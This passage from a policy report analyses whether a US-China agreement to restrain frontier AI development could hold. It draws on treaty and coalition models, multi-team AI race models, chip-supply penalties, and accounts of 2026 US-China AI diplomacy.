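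Some lesser powers also matter because of what they supply. A country that makes essential equipment for chip factories may have no AI programme to restrain, but it could decide whether outsiders can build one. The model leaves out such countries. It also leaves out the possibility that a government might expand its AI programme in order to be paid to stop. Finally, it assumes that countries leave one at a time. If two lesser powers could leave together and cooperate, the superpowers might have to pay them more.

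### Starting with two and adding others

The superpowers don't have to decide at the outset which states will join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that an agreement can avoid much of the tradeoff between breadth and depth if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later. They call this strategy "sequential construction". The founders set a demanding standard, newcomers have to accept it, and the organisation's rules make the standard hard to weaken.

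Suppose five countries have ideal depths of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3. Only members benefit, and each country prefers joining to staying out at any depth up to twice its ideal. If all five negotiate together and each can veto anything deeper than its ideal, they end up at 3. If the first two start alone and agree on 9, the next two will join later because 9 is below their limits of 12 and 10. The fifth, whose limit is 6, will stay out. If changing the standard requires unanimity, the later members can't lower it on their own, so the result is four members at a depth of 9 instead of five at a depth of 3.

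Downs and colleagues tested their argument against the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements. The European case fits the illustration well. The six founders of the European Economic Community agreed on deeper integration than some of their neighbours wanted, and several of those neighbours later joined on the founders' terms. But we can't tell from this history how much the order of entry mattered. Keen founders might have integrated deeply anyway, and the later members may have joined because their preferences had changed.

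European integration also gave outsiders a reason to accept terms they wouldn't have chosen, because countries outside the common market couldn't enjoy its benefits. An AI agreement, by contrast, makes other countries safer whether or not they join. In the coalition model without payments, the country with a weight of 0.2 gets less by joining the superpowers than by staying out, whether they invite it at the start or five years later. Admitting countries in stages would help only if members could keep something valuable to themselves, such as access to chips or to the most capable AI systems, or if later entrants came to fear the technology more.

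Harstad describes another way the prospect of new members can help a small coalition. In Harstad's model of climate treaties, countries invest less in clean technology before a treaty comes up for renewal, because those that have invested are asked for deeper cuts. Short treaties therefore work badly, but a small coalition may still choose one in the hope that more countries will join at the next renewal. A country that leaves can then expect the others to switch to a shorter and worse treaty. This makes leaving less attractive, so the coalition can be larger than the basic model allows. The argument may apply to AI if governments hold back investment that would make restraint easier for them, but the model does not show that they would.

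The superpowers would also have less time to deal with outsiders than the European Economic Community did, which admitted its first new members after 15 years. If the fastest outsider would reach a frozen AI frontier in about 25 months, the superpowers would have about that long to admit it, slow it down or resume development.

### Races with more than two competitors

If the superpowers fail to bring in the lesser powers, they may face a race with three or more competitors. In most models, such a race is more dangerous than a race between two, although the reason differs from model to model, and in some cases an extra competitor makes the race safer.

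The oldest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that preceded their 2016 paper. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

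If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry that winning with low safety would cause a disaster.

| Teams | Chance of a disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance if everyone knows every team's capability |
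|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The table uses values of 1 for both μ and e. The results differ if each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams still add to the danger when μ is low, but they can reduce it when μ is high. With a μ of 4 and an e of 0.5, adding a third team lowers the chance of a disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number.

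Their model treats the teams as equals before the draw, but lesser AI powers are not the leaders' equals. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that competitors will compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners on safety if they discover that they are close. A lesser power that is clearly far behind may therefore do little to hurry the leaders.

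*To regulate or not* (2019) models a population of developers who copy the most successful strategy. With two teams in each race, safe development can spread without regulation under some conditions. With more teams, those conditions disappear, and there is a wider range of cases in which unsafe development prevails even though everyone would be better off with safe development.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical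 number of them, but above that number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

If countries behave the same way, a few more AI powers could turn a race that the superpowers expect to gain from into one that everyone would prefer to stop. That would make an agreement more valuable, but it would not lead any country to stop alone. The comparison is loose, however, because the model holds total resources fixed. It fits a lesser power that draws chips and researchers away from the leaders better than one that adds its own.

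Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models competing AI companies in one country, each with its own computing power. Each company decides how much of that power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe ruins all of them, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the market.

| Companies | Share of compute spent on capability research | Months to complete development | Chance of a catastrophe |
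|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Each additional company is one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces each company's share of the overall danger, which gives each less reason to slow down. This second effect depends on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, companies may become more cautious as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five companies. Gan chose the figures for three companies to match a scenario and calculated the others from them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

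If two of the three companies merged, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%, whereas a common rule for all three would cut it to 6%. Much of the benefit of restraint therefore depends on including the last competitor, at least when it is as capable as the others.

Gan also calculates how rivals respond when one company slows down a little. With two companies, the other always slows down too. With four, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what a company keeps whether or not it wins, and otherwise they speed up. Restraint by one competitor is therefore more likely to spread in a race between two.

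Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which came a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, seems to contradict all this. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Recklessness is worst with two competitors and declines as more join, because a player who loosens restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins when there are many players.

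The result depends on how much the players want to win. Let a catastrophe be worth −1, losing safely 0 and winning v. Polborn's condition for an equilibrium implies that the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)v/[N(N + v)], where N is the number of players. Going from two players to three reduces the temptation only if v is below 1, that is, if the players fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. When v is 0.5, the expression falls from 0.100 to 0.095, but when v is 5, it rises from 0.36 to 0.42.

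These figures also apply only if the third player is no keener to win than the first two. Only the keenest player's v counts, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than that player. If the two superpowers have a v of 0.5, adding a third country with a v above about 0.53 makes the race more dangerous than it was with two.

In the extreme case of the small-state problem, a third country has loosened its restrictions as far as they will go. Keeping their own restrictions tight then makes two superpowers no safer and less likely to win. The model assumes that every player can cause the same catastrophe from the start, but a country well behind the frontier may not yet be able to. In that case, the two superpowers could gain from restraining themselves without that country's participation, but only until it caught up.

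## The case that treaty design can remove the tradeoff

A treaty can lose depth as it gains members for two reasons. Reluctant members may insist on a weak standard that applies to everyone, or countries may refuse to join a demanding treaty because they can benefit from others' restraint without joining. Both problems depend partly on the treaty's terms. Negotiators can let members promise different amounts, penalise countries that stay out, or threaten to settle for a short-term treaty if too few join.

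### When members can promise different amounts

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the usual tradeoff to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Downs and colleagues made that assumption when they argued for starting with a few keen states. Many treaties set different terms for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emission limits. Suppose two countries want to clean up a lake that they share with a less willing third. Weakening their own promises wouldn't help attract the third country, which also wants them to pollute less, so they can promise deep cuts themselves and ask it for a small one.

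In Gilligan's model, each country has an ideal level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero. Its loss is the square of the gap between its pollution and its ideal, plus the squares of the other countries' pollution levels. A randomly chosen country proposes a treaty that lists the invited countries and a limit for each. If they all accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, a round passes without a treaty and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is in effect, members punish cheating by returning to their pre-treaty levels for a fixed number of rounds.

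The proposer offers each country just enough to make it sign and comply. If another country joins and cuts its pollution even slightly, the existing members become better off than they need to be, so the proposer can ask them for more. The proposer therefore invites everyone. A new member never leads the other members, except perhaps the proposer, to pollute more.

In one example, four countries have an ideal level of 1, a fifth has an ideal of 2, and δ is 0.98.

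| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth country | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Three other willing countries, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Gilligan excludes problems where the aim is to agree on a single policy, such as monetary union, where members share one money supply. European governments did argue about whether a core group of countries should adopt the euro first. He expects his result to hold where members can keep the benefits to themselves, as in trade, but he did not model that case.

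A more serious limitation is that the treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts. The fifth country loses 0.74 per round as a member and would lose only 0.55 if the others went ahead without it. It signs because refusing would mean another round with no treaty, in which it would lose 4. The rule therefore excludes by assumption the free riding that keeps coalitions small in Barrett's models.

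It isn't clear that the other four countries would refuse to go ahead without the fifth. Each of the three that aren't proposing loses 1.68 by holding another round of talks instead of going ahead. If the fifth then signs, each gains 2.45 in every later round, so waiting is worthwhile if they expect it to sign. But the fifth country would accept up to two rounds without a treaty if it expected the others to go ahead without it afterwards.

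Setting different obligations for different members still helps a little when outsiders can free ride. In the coalition model, a lesser power with a weight of 0.2 would not join two superpowers if it had to supply the 0.44 units of restraint that would be best for the three jointly. It would join if the superpowers did their full share and asked it for no more than about 0.22. Each superpower's payoff would then be 2.20, compared with 2.04 without the lesser power and 2.26 if they paid it to do its full share.

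But a lighter obligation is another form of payment. It can't raise the members' joint payoff above the maximum, so it can't satisfy a group of lesser powers that, as the payment thresholds showed, together require more than that maximum.

Gilligan's result also holds only if countries' restraint adds up, so that some countries' deep cuts make up for another's shallow one. Some AI dangers may add up, for instance if every large project carries its own risk of an accident. Others may depend on the least careful country, as in Polborn's model. If only the highest level of pollution mattered in the five-country example, the treaty would reduce it from 2 to 1.34, and the other four countries' cuts would achieve nothing.

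A ban on a dangerous capability is closer to this second case, because exempting one member could defeat its purpose. The ban needs a common limit that even the least willing member accepts, which brings the tradeoff back. Members could still receive different rewards for accepting it.

### When everyone must make the same effort

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, keep the common standard that Gilligan had criticised. They concede that individual quotas could bring every country into a treaty, but consider them unrealistic because governments usually set contributions by general rules to avoid haggling.

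In the model, the largest state chooses a level of effort, *a*, and which states must match it. A state of size w adds wa^b to a public good at a cost of a^c, where b is below 1 and c is above 1. If a member cheats, everyone stops contributing for a few rounds and then resumes.

The same effort burdens every member equally, but a small state's effort produces less, so it has more to gain by cheating. The more effort the leading state demands, the larger a country has to be to stay in. The leading state must also be willing to punish cheating by halting the whole arrangement, even though it could expel the cheat and carry on.

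Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds in which the leading state's size ranged from 0.65 to 1 and the other states' sizes added up to 2. In worlds with many small states, increasing the leading state's size over that range raised the effort from 1.80 to 2.86 but reduced the combined size of its partners from 0.88 to 0.64. A dominant power therefore gets more effort from a narrower coalition. It also struggles to threaten small states credibly, because halting the joint effort would hurt it more than their cheating does.

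The model has only one leading state, but its formulas can describe a world with two large powers. Suppose the two powers have sizes 1 and 0.9, and there are four small states. The other values come from one of the paper's examples (b = 0.8, c = 1.05, δ = 0.99 and two rounds of punishment).

| Size of each small state | Effort if the two powers act alone | Effort if all six contribute | Coalition the leading power prefers |
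|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.4 | Not possible | The two powers |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 4.0 | All six |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 | All six |

States of size 0.01 stay out. At any standard such a small state would be willing to meet, the leading power would rather expel it for cheating than halt everything, so the small state can free ride without fear of punishment. The two powers accept a slightly lower standard to include states of size 0.05, because the extra contributors are worth it. States of size 0.1 create no tradeoff, since a larger coalition makes more effort worthwhile and these states are big enough to match that effort.

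Two powers alone can thus end up with a shallow agreement even when they could enforce a deeper one. In one of the paper's examples, a leading state of size 0.86 and a partner of size 0.85 choose an effort of only 2.88. With three more partners, the smallest of size 0.17, they choose 14.98. The exact figures depend on costs rising only slightly faster than contributions, but the underlying reason, that each contributor benefits from what the others add, applies more generally.

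Stone and colleagues admit that their agreement is not fully renegotiation-proof. They assume the coalition collapses if the leading state readmits a cheating state without punishing it, although the members would have good reason to forgive. Their model, like the coalition model, understates the danger a small state could pose in AI.

In this model, every state joins when members can easily withhold the benefits of cooperation from outsiders. Members of an AI agreement couldn't withhold the safety that their restraint brings, but they could withhold other benefits.

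### Penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol combined limits on ozone-destroying chemicals with restrictions on trade with non-members. Under *Article 4*, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting these chemicals to them in 1993. Members also had to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals and discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

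The parties could exempt a country that had not joined but could show that it met the limits, so the penalty targeted countries that failed to restrain themselves, whether or not they signed. It could cut an outsider off from both customers and suppliers. But the treaty's near-universal membership doesn't show how much the penalty mattered, because, as Barrett pointed out, every industrial country had reason to want a ban anyway.

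Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated what a penalty could achieve in a harder case. Each member of his proposed club sets a carbon price at or above an agreed target and charges a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

At a target price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, with all other high-income countries in the club and no tariff, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7.0 billion by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out.

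| Target carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Tariff that secures most or all of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | About 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

Without a tariff on outsiders, no region joined at any carbon price. With a target price of $100, most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining unless the tariff was among the highest, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price across the world was lower than with a target of $50. Deeper cuts raise the cost of joining without raising the cost of a given tariff to outsiders. A penalty therefore allows a broad treaty to go deeper, but beyond some point deeper cuts again mean fewer members.

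Penalties can also succeed where payments fail, because they cost nothing if everyone joins. In the earlier example of two superpowers and four lesser powers with a weight of 0.2 each, the members could not raise enough money for the payments. A lesser power gets 0.78 as a member of the six-country coalition and 1.36 if it leaves, so a penalty of just over 0.57 would keep it in. With all six countries restraining themselves, each superpower would get 3.92, compared with 2.16 if only the two superpowers did.

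Members must be willing to impose the penalty if a country refuses to join. In Nordhaus's model they are, because small tariffs enrich the countries that impose them at the expense of the countries they target. With a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, two regions stay out. The tariffs reduce total income by $0.7 billion a year, while the club brings gains of $228 billion.

He assumes, however, that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Hagen and Schneider (2021) found that if outsiders do retaliate, trade sanctions make a small coalition less attractive to its members and a large one more attractive, so sanctions work only once a coalition is already large.

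The founders' economic weight can affect how deep an agreement goes, even when every country joins. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a climate club founded by the European Union alone could achieve 33% of the best possible cut in emissions, rising to 68% as the United States and then China are added as founders, with all countries complying in each case. This supports starting with the largest powers, provided they have something that other countries can't easily do without.

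Nordhaus favours a common carbon price partly because negotiable shares can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three regions divide a gain of 300 equally, and any two can change the split. Two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them more than 110 to switch sides. Requiring everyone's consent to changes would prevent this, but it would also give every region a veto.

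### Chips, machines and cloud access as a penalty

An AI agreement could offer its members chips, chipmaking machines and access to cloud computing, and deny these to outsiders. Plan A would put the supply of new AI chips under joint American and Chinese control, which would let the two governments penalize outsiders by withholding chips if the countries that supply the chip industry cooperated.

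Unlike a tariff, this penalty would slow an outsider down even if it didn't persuade the outsider to join. If losing chips halved the own research of an outsider 18 months behind a frozen frontier, the outsider would need about 40 months to catch up instead of 25, assuming half of its progress had come from diffusion. If four fifths had, it would need about 49 months instead of 36. A chip shortage would do little to stop it from copying algorithms.

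Members that fear the outsider's programme also have a direct reason to carry out the threat. But suppliers lose the sales, while the extra safety benefits everyone. Suppose a sale would earn a supplier 3 and the resulting danger would harm each of six members, including the supplier, by 1. The supplier would gain 2 by selling, although the six together would lose 3. The others could afford to compensate it for not selling, but if several countries could supply the outsider, the others would have to win over every one of those countries. A supplier may therefore need to be a member even if it has no advanced AI of its own to restrain.

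The threats also differ in how quickly they work. A provider can cut off cloud access at once, but this hardly hurts a country with its own data centres. A ban on chip sales leaves the outsider with the chips it has already bought. Withholding chipmaking machines works more slowly still if the outsider already has working factories. A penalty that takes years to hurt would not help much against a breakout that could succeed within months.

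Members would receive chips as a reward for joining, and they could use those chips to break the agreement. A climate club's reward, access to export markets, does not give members a comparable way to cheat. Members of the AI agreement would have to monitor how others used the chips, which would bring the usual difficulties of inspection.

A country that could be shut out may also build its own supply. Suppose this takes N years and ends the penalty. Ignoring the cost of building, the yearly penalty needed to deter the country from staying out is then 1/(1 − δ^N) times what it would be if the penalty were permanent, where δ is the yearly discount factor. If δ is 0.9, the penalty must be about 1.5 times as large when building takes ten years, 2.4 times when it takes five and 5.3 times when it takes two.

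The cost of building an independent supply would deter some countries, but a government that expected the threat could start building one before the agreement existed. A member might also keep a domestic industry as insurance against later exclusion. The powers whose participation matters most are probably the best able to do either. Supply controls are therefore more promising against lesser powers that depend on imports than against either superpower, and repeated threats could reduce the dependence that makes them effective.

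### The threat of a short treaty

Members of an environmental treaty may be able to discourage free riding without trade restrictions by threatening to agree only to a short treaty, which would weaken everyone's investment in clean technology. Battaglini and Harstad (2012) found in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* that joining becomes attractive because only large coalitions commit to long treaties.

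Suppose one expected member stays out. Harstad's survey gives two conditions for the threat to hold the coalition together:

- The remaining members must prefer a short treaty to a long one without the absent country. They won't if the coalition is so large that one missing country hardly matters.
- The absent country must lose more from the others' low investment than it saves by staying out.

Both conditions depend on δ and on the cost of building up clean technology relative to using less energy. Harstad's formulas give these limits when δ is 0.9.

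| Cost of technology relative to using less energy | Largest coalition the threat can hold together |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |

If technology is cheap, the solution depends heavily on investment, so a short treaty harms its members, and those in a very large coalition would not accept one for the sake of a single country. If technology is expensive, countries invest little in any case, so the threat of a short treaty has little force and the limit on coalition size falls back to three.

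The result also depends on the order of events. Harstad reports that Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed the timing so that short treaties no longer discouraged investment, and found that the coalition was again small. Participation can also be low if countries invest before deciding whether to join.

For AI, the corresponding investments might be in safety research or equipment for verifying compliance. The threat of a short treaty would work only if governments neglected these investments before a renewal, fearing that investing would lead to tighter limits. It would also fail if governments preferred a short treaty anyway. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause that ends before the response window becomes too short is easier to keep than a longer one. Two superpowers might therefore choose a short agreement for their own security, and a lesser power that stayed out would have no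 reason to see it as punishment for that choice.

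## How concentrated frontier AI is, and what the two powers have agreed

The case for a two-power agreement depends on the United States and China controlling most of the AI that matters. They lead in building the most capable models, but China appears to have far less computing power than the United States, other countries supply essential parts of the chip industry, and openly released models let many countries run systems they could not have built. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to slow down AI development.

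### How far ahead the two leaders are

A country's compute is the total processing power of its AI chips. In the Plan A figures that Forethought reported, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8% just before the two reach an agreement in 2029, which leaves 12% for everyone else. These are scenario projections, so they are weaker evidence than a count of installed chips would be.

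Any such share also depends on whether a data centre counts towards the country where it stands or the country whose companies use it. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The United States has a much smaller lead in the quality of its models. The AI Futures Project put it at four to eight months in August 2026. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also puts the lead at months rather than years. Both estimates are expert judgements, not scores on a single test.

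Because China's progress owes much to copying, a short lag is poor evidence of how fast it would advance on its own.

China's access to American chips remains limited. The most advanced one it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's best. President Donald Trump signalled in December 2025 that he would allow these sales, but CSIS reported that no H200s appeared to have reached China since. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate warrants some caution.

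If the compute figures are roughly right, a pause could be harder to sustain than in the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would have about 32% of the leader's research capacity, compared with 13% in that example. The pause could then be sustained for 2.5 to 8 months instead of 18.9.

### What other countries can do

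Other countries could affect a two-power agreement by building advanced models, supplying the chip industry, or running models that someone else has released.

France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train their own models, as do developers in the Gulf states, South Korea and Japan, but none of them leads the frontier. How far behind these countries are depends on whether one measures the models they build or the models they can use, since a country whose own models are well behind can still download a better one.

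ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the fast memory these chips need, and Japanese companies provide chipmaking chemicals and equipment. If the superpowers wanted to withhold chips from outsiders, they would need these countries' help. Taiwan is also at the centre of the two powers' rivalry. When Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, Xi warned that the Taiwan issue could disrupt relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

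The largest group is countries that could run or adapt open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, without paying for the original training.

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and governments have trouble containing them. In the autumn of 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

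Open weights could shorten the time that a two-power pause can last. Suppose a country's own models are 18 months behind the frontier and it adopts an open model that is only six months behind. If the superpowers then stop and the country's own research continues at its old pace, the catch-up formula gives these times:

| Share of the country's progress that came from diffusion | Catch-up time from its own model | Catch-up time from the open model |
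|---|---|---|
| Half | 25 months | 10 months |
| Four fifths | 36 months | 19 months |

The shorter times apply only to a country that can improve on the open model, which takes much more compute and expertise than running it. Many countries could only run it. The superpowers could forbid new open releases during a pause but could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

### Governments have to bind their own companies

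Each superpower has several competing AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and others in China. A government that could not impose a common rule on its companies could offer its rival little restraint.

Governments may also disagree internally about which restrictions to impose. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said his department and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had different views on chip restrictions. He played down the differences afterwards, saying that officials were all following Trump's instructions. Companies have their own interests too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that restricting chip sales deprives American firms of a huge market and speeds up China's efforts to supply itself.

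### Would the pair hold without payments?

If compute represents weight in the coalition model, the one-third condition requires China to have at least half as much compute as the United States, but it is projected to have a tenth as much.

The table applies the model to these projections, assuming that the compute outside the two superpowers is spread over many small countries.

| | Before the agreement | 2040 |
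|---|---|---|
| US share of compute | 80% | 35% |
| Chinese share | 8% | 20% |
| Share of all other countries | 12% | 45% |
| China's share of the pair's weight | 9% | 36% |
| Is the pair stable without payments? | No | Yes |
| Share of the possible gain that the pair secures | 40% | 23% |
| Could payments hold every country in? | Yes | No |

Before the agreement, China would do better outside a pair with the United States, but the United States could cover China's loss with about 42% of its own gain. It could also ask China for only half the restraint that would be best for the two countries jointly. By 2040 China would have enough weight to stay in the pair without payments, but the two countries would control much less of the problem.

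Compute is only a proxy for a country's weight, and other measures give different answers. China's economy is more than half the size of the American one at market exchange rates, so by that measure both countries would have enough weight. By population, the United States would have too little, since China has about four times as many people.

The deeper problem is that a country's weight in the model combines its stake in restraint with its capacity to exercise it, even though a country with little compute could still lose everything in a catastrophe. Suppose the two powers have equal stakes, but the United States can exercise ten times as much restraint at the same cost per unit. Each gets a benefit of 1 from every unit of restraint, and supplying q units costs the United States q²/2 and China 5q².

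| | US payoff | Chinese payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Both do what is best for them jointly | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Now the United States is the reluctant party, because it takes on most of the restraint while China gets half of the benefit. China could compensate it, perhaps with concessions on other issues. So even exact compute shares would not determine which side needs compensation.

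### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing had discussed AI before 2026. At a summit in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the form and substance of those talks were unclear. A year later, they agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Nover reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

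At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The summit achieved little else on technology, and the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" in that area in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it but announced no result on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

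Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As it ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Hours later, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. China calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to systems that exceed human abilities.

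Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

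The next session was due in November. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plans for the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit nor the Chinese accounts of it mentioned a November session. The dialogue has therefore met at least once, without an announced result.

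After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese accounts don't mention military AI, so the commitment is reported only by the American side. In Xinhua's version, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI should always remain under human control. The longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military commitment would work.

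Everything the two governments have agreed so far is shallow.

| Item | What it asks of each government | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety talks (May) and dialogue (September) | To meet and exchange views | None |
| Incident channel (September) | To warn the other of serious incidents | Slight, if they use it |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected in November) | To share some of what it knows about testing | Slight |
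| Human control of military AI (November) | To keep humans involved in major operations | Slight at most |

Both governments have their own reasons to keep humans in command of their forces, so they may give up little by promising it. Neither could easily check whether the other's officers were making decisions or just approving what a machine recommended.

Governments give up slightly more by using the incident channel, because reporting an accident also reveals a weakness. But the channel relies on voluntary reports, so it would not help uncover a secret breakout. Sharing testing methods could matter more in the long run, because common tests could help the two sides agree on which systems are dangerous.

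### Why they have agreed so little

One explanation is that the United States does not want to give up its lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. This position resembles Fearon's account of American leaders in the 1950s, who expected to win the arms race. It also suggests that Washington thinks part of the danger comes from China, whereas in the more hopeful models the danger threatens both sides whoever causes it.

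Others emphasise mistrust. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), experts describe rivalry and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, but see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may be a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China reason to reveal little, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections would predict.

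The two governments may also want different kinds of agreement. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A month later, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss rules that would apply worldwide, Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If China means this, it sees a two-power agreement as a step towards a broad one, not a substitute for it. But such statements are easy to make, and neither included an offer to limit China's own development.

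A more favourable interpretation is that the two sides have only just begun. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship's stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. But they had already agreed in 2023 to talk about AI, so a new dialogue is not in itself evidence of progress towards restraint.

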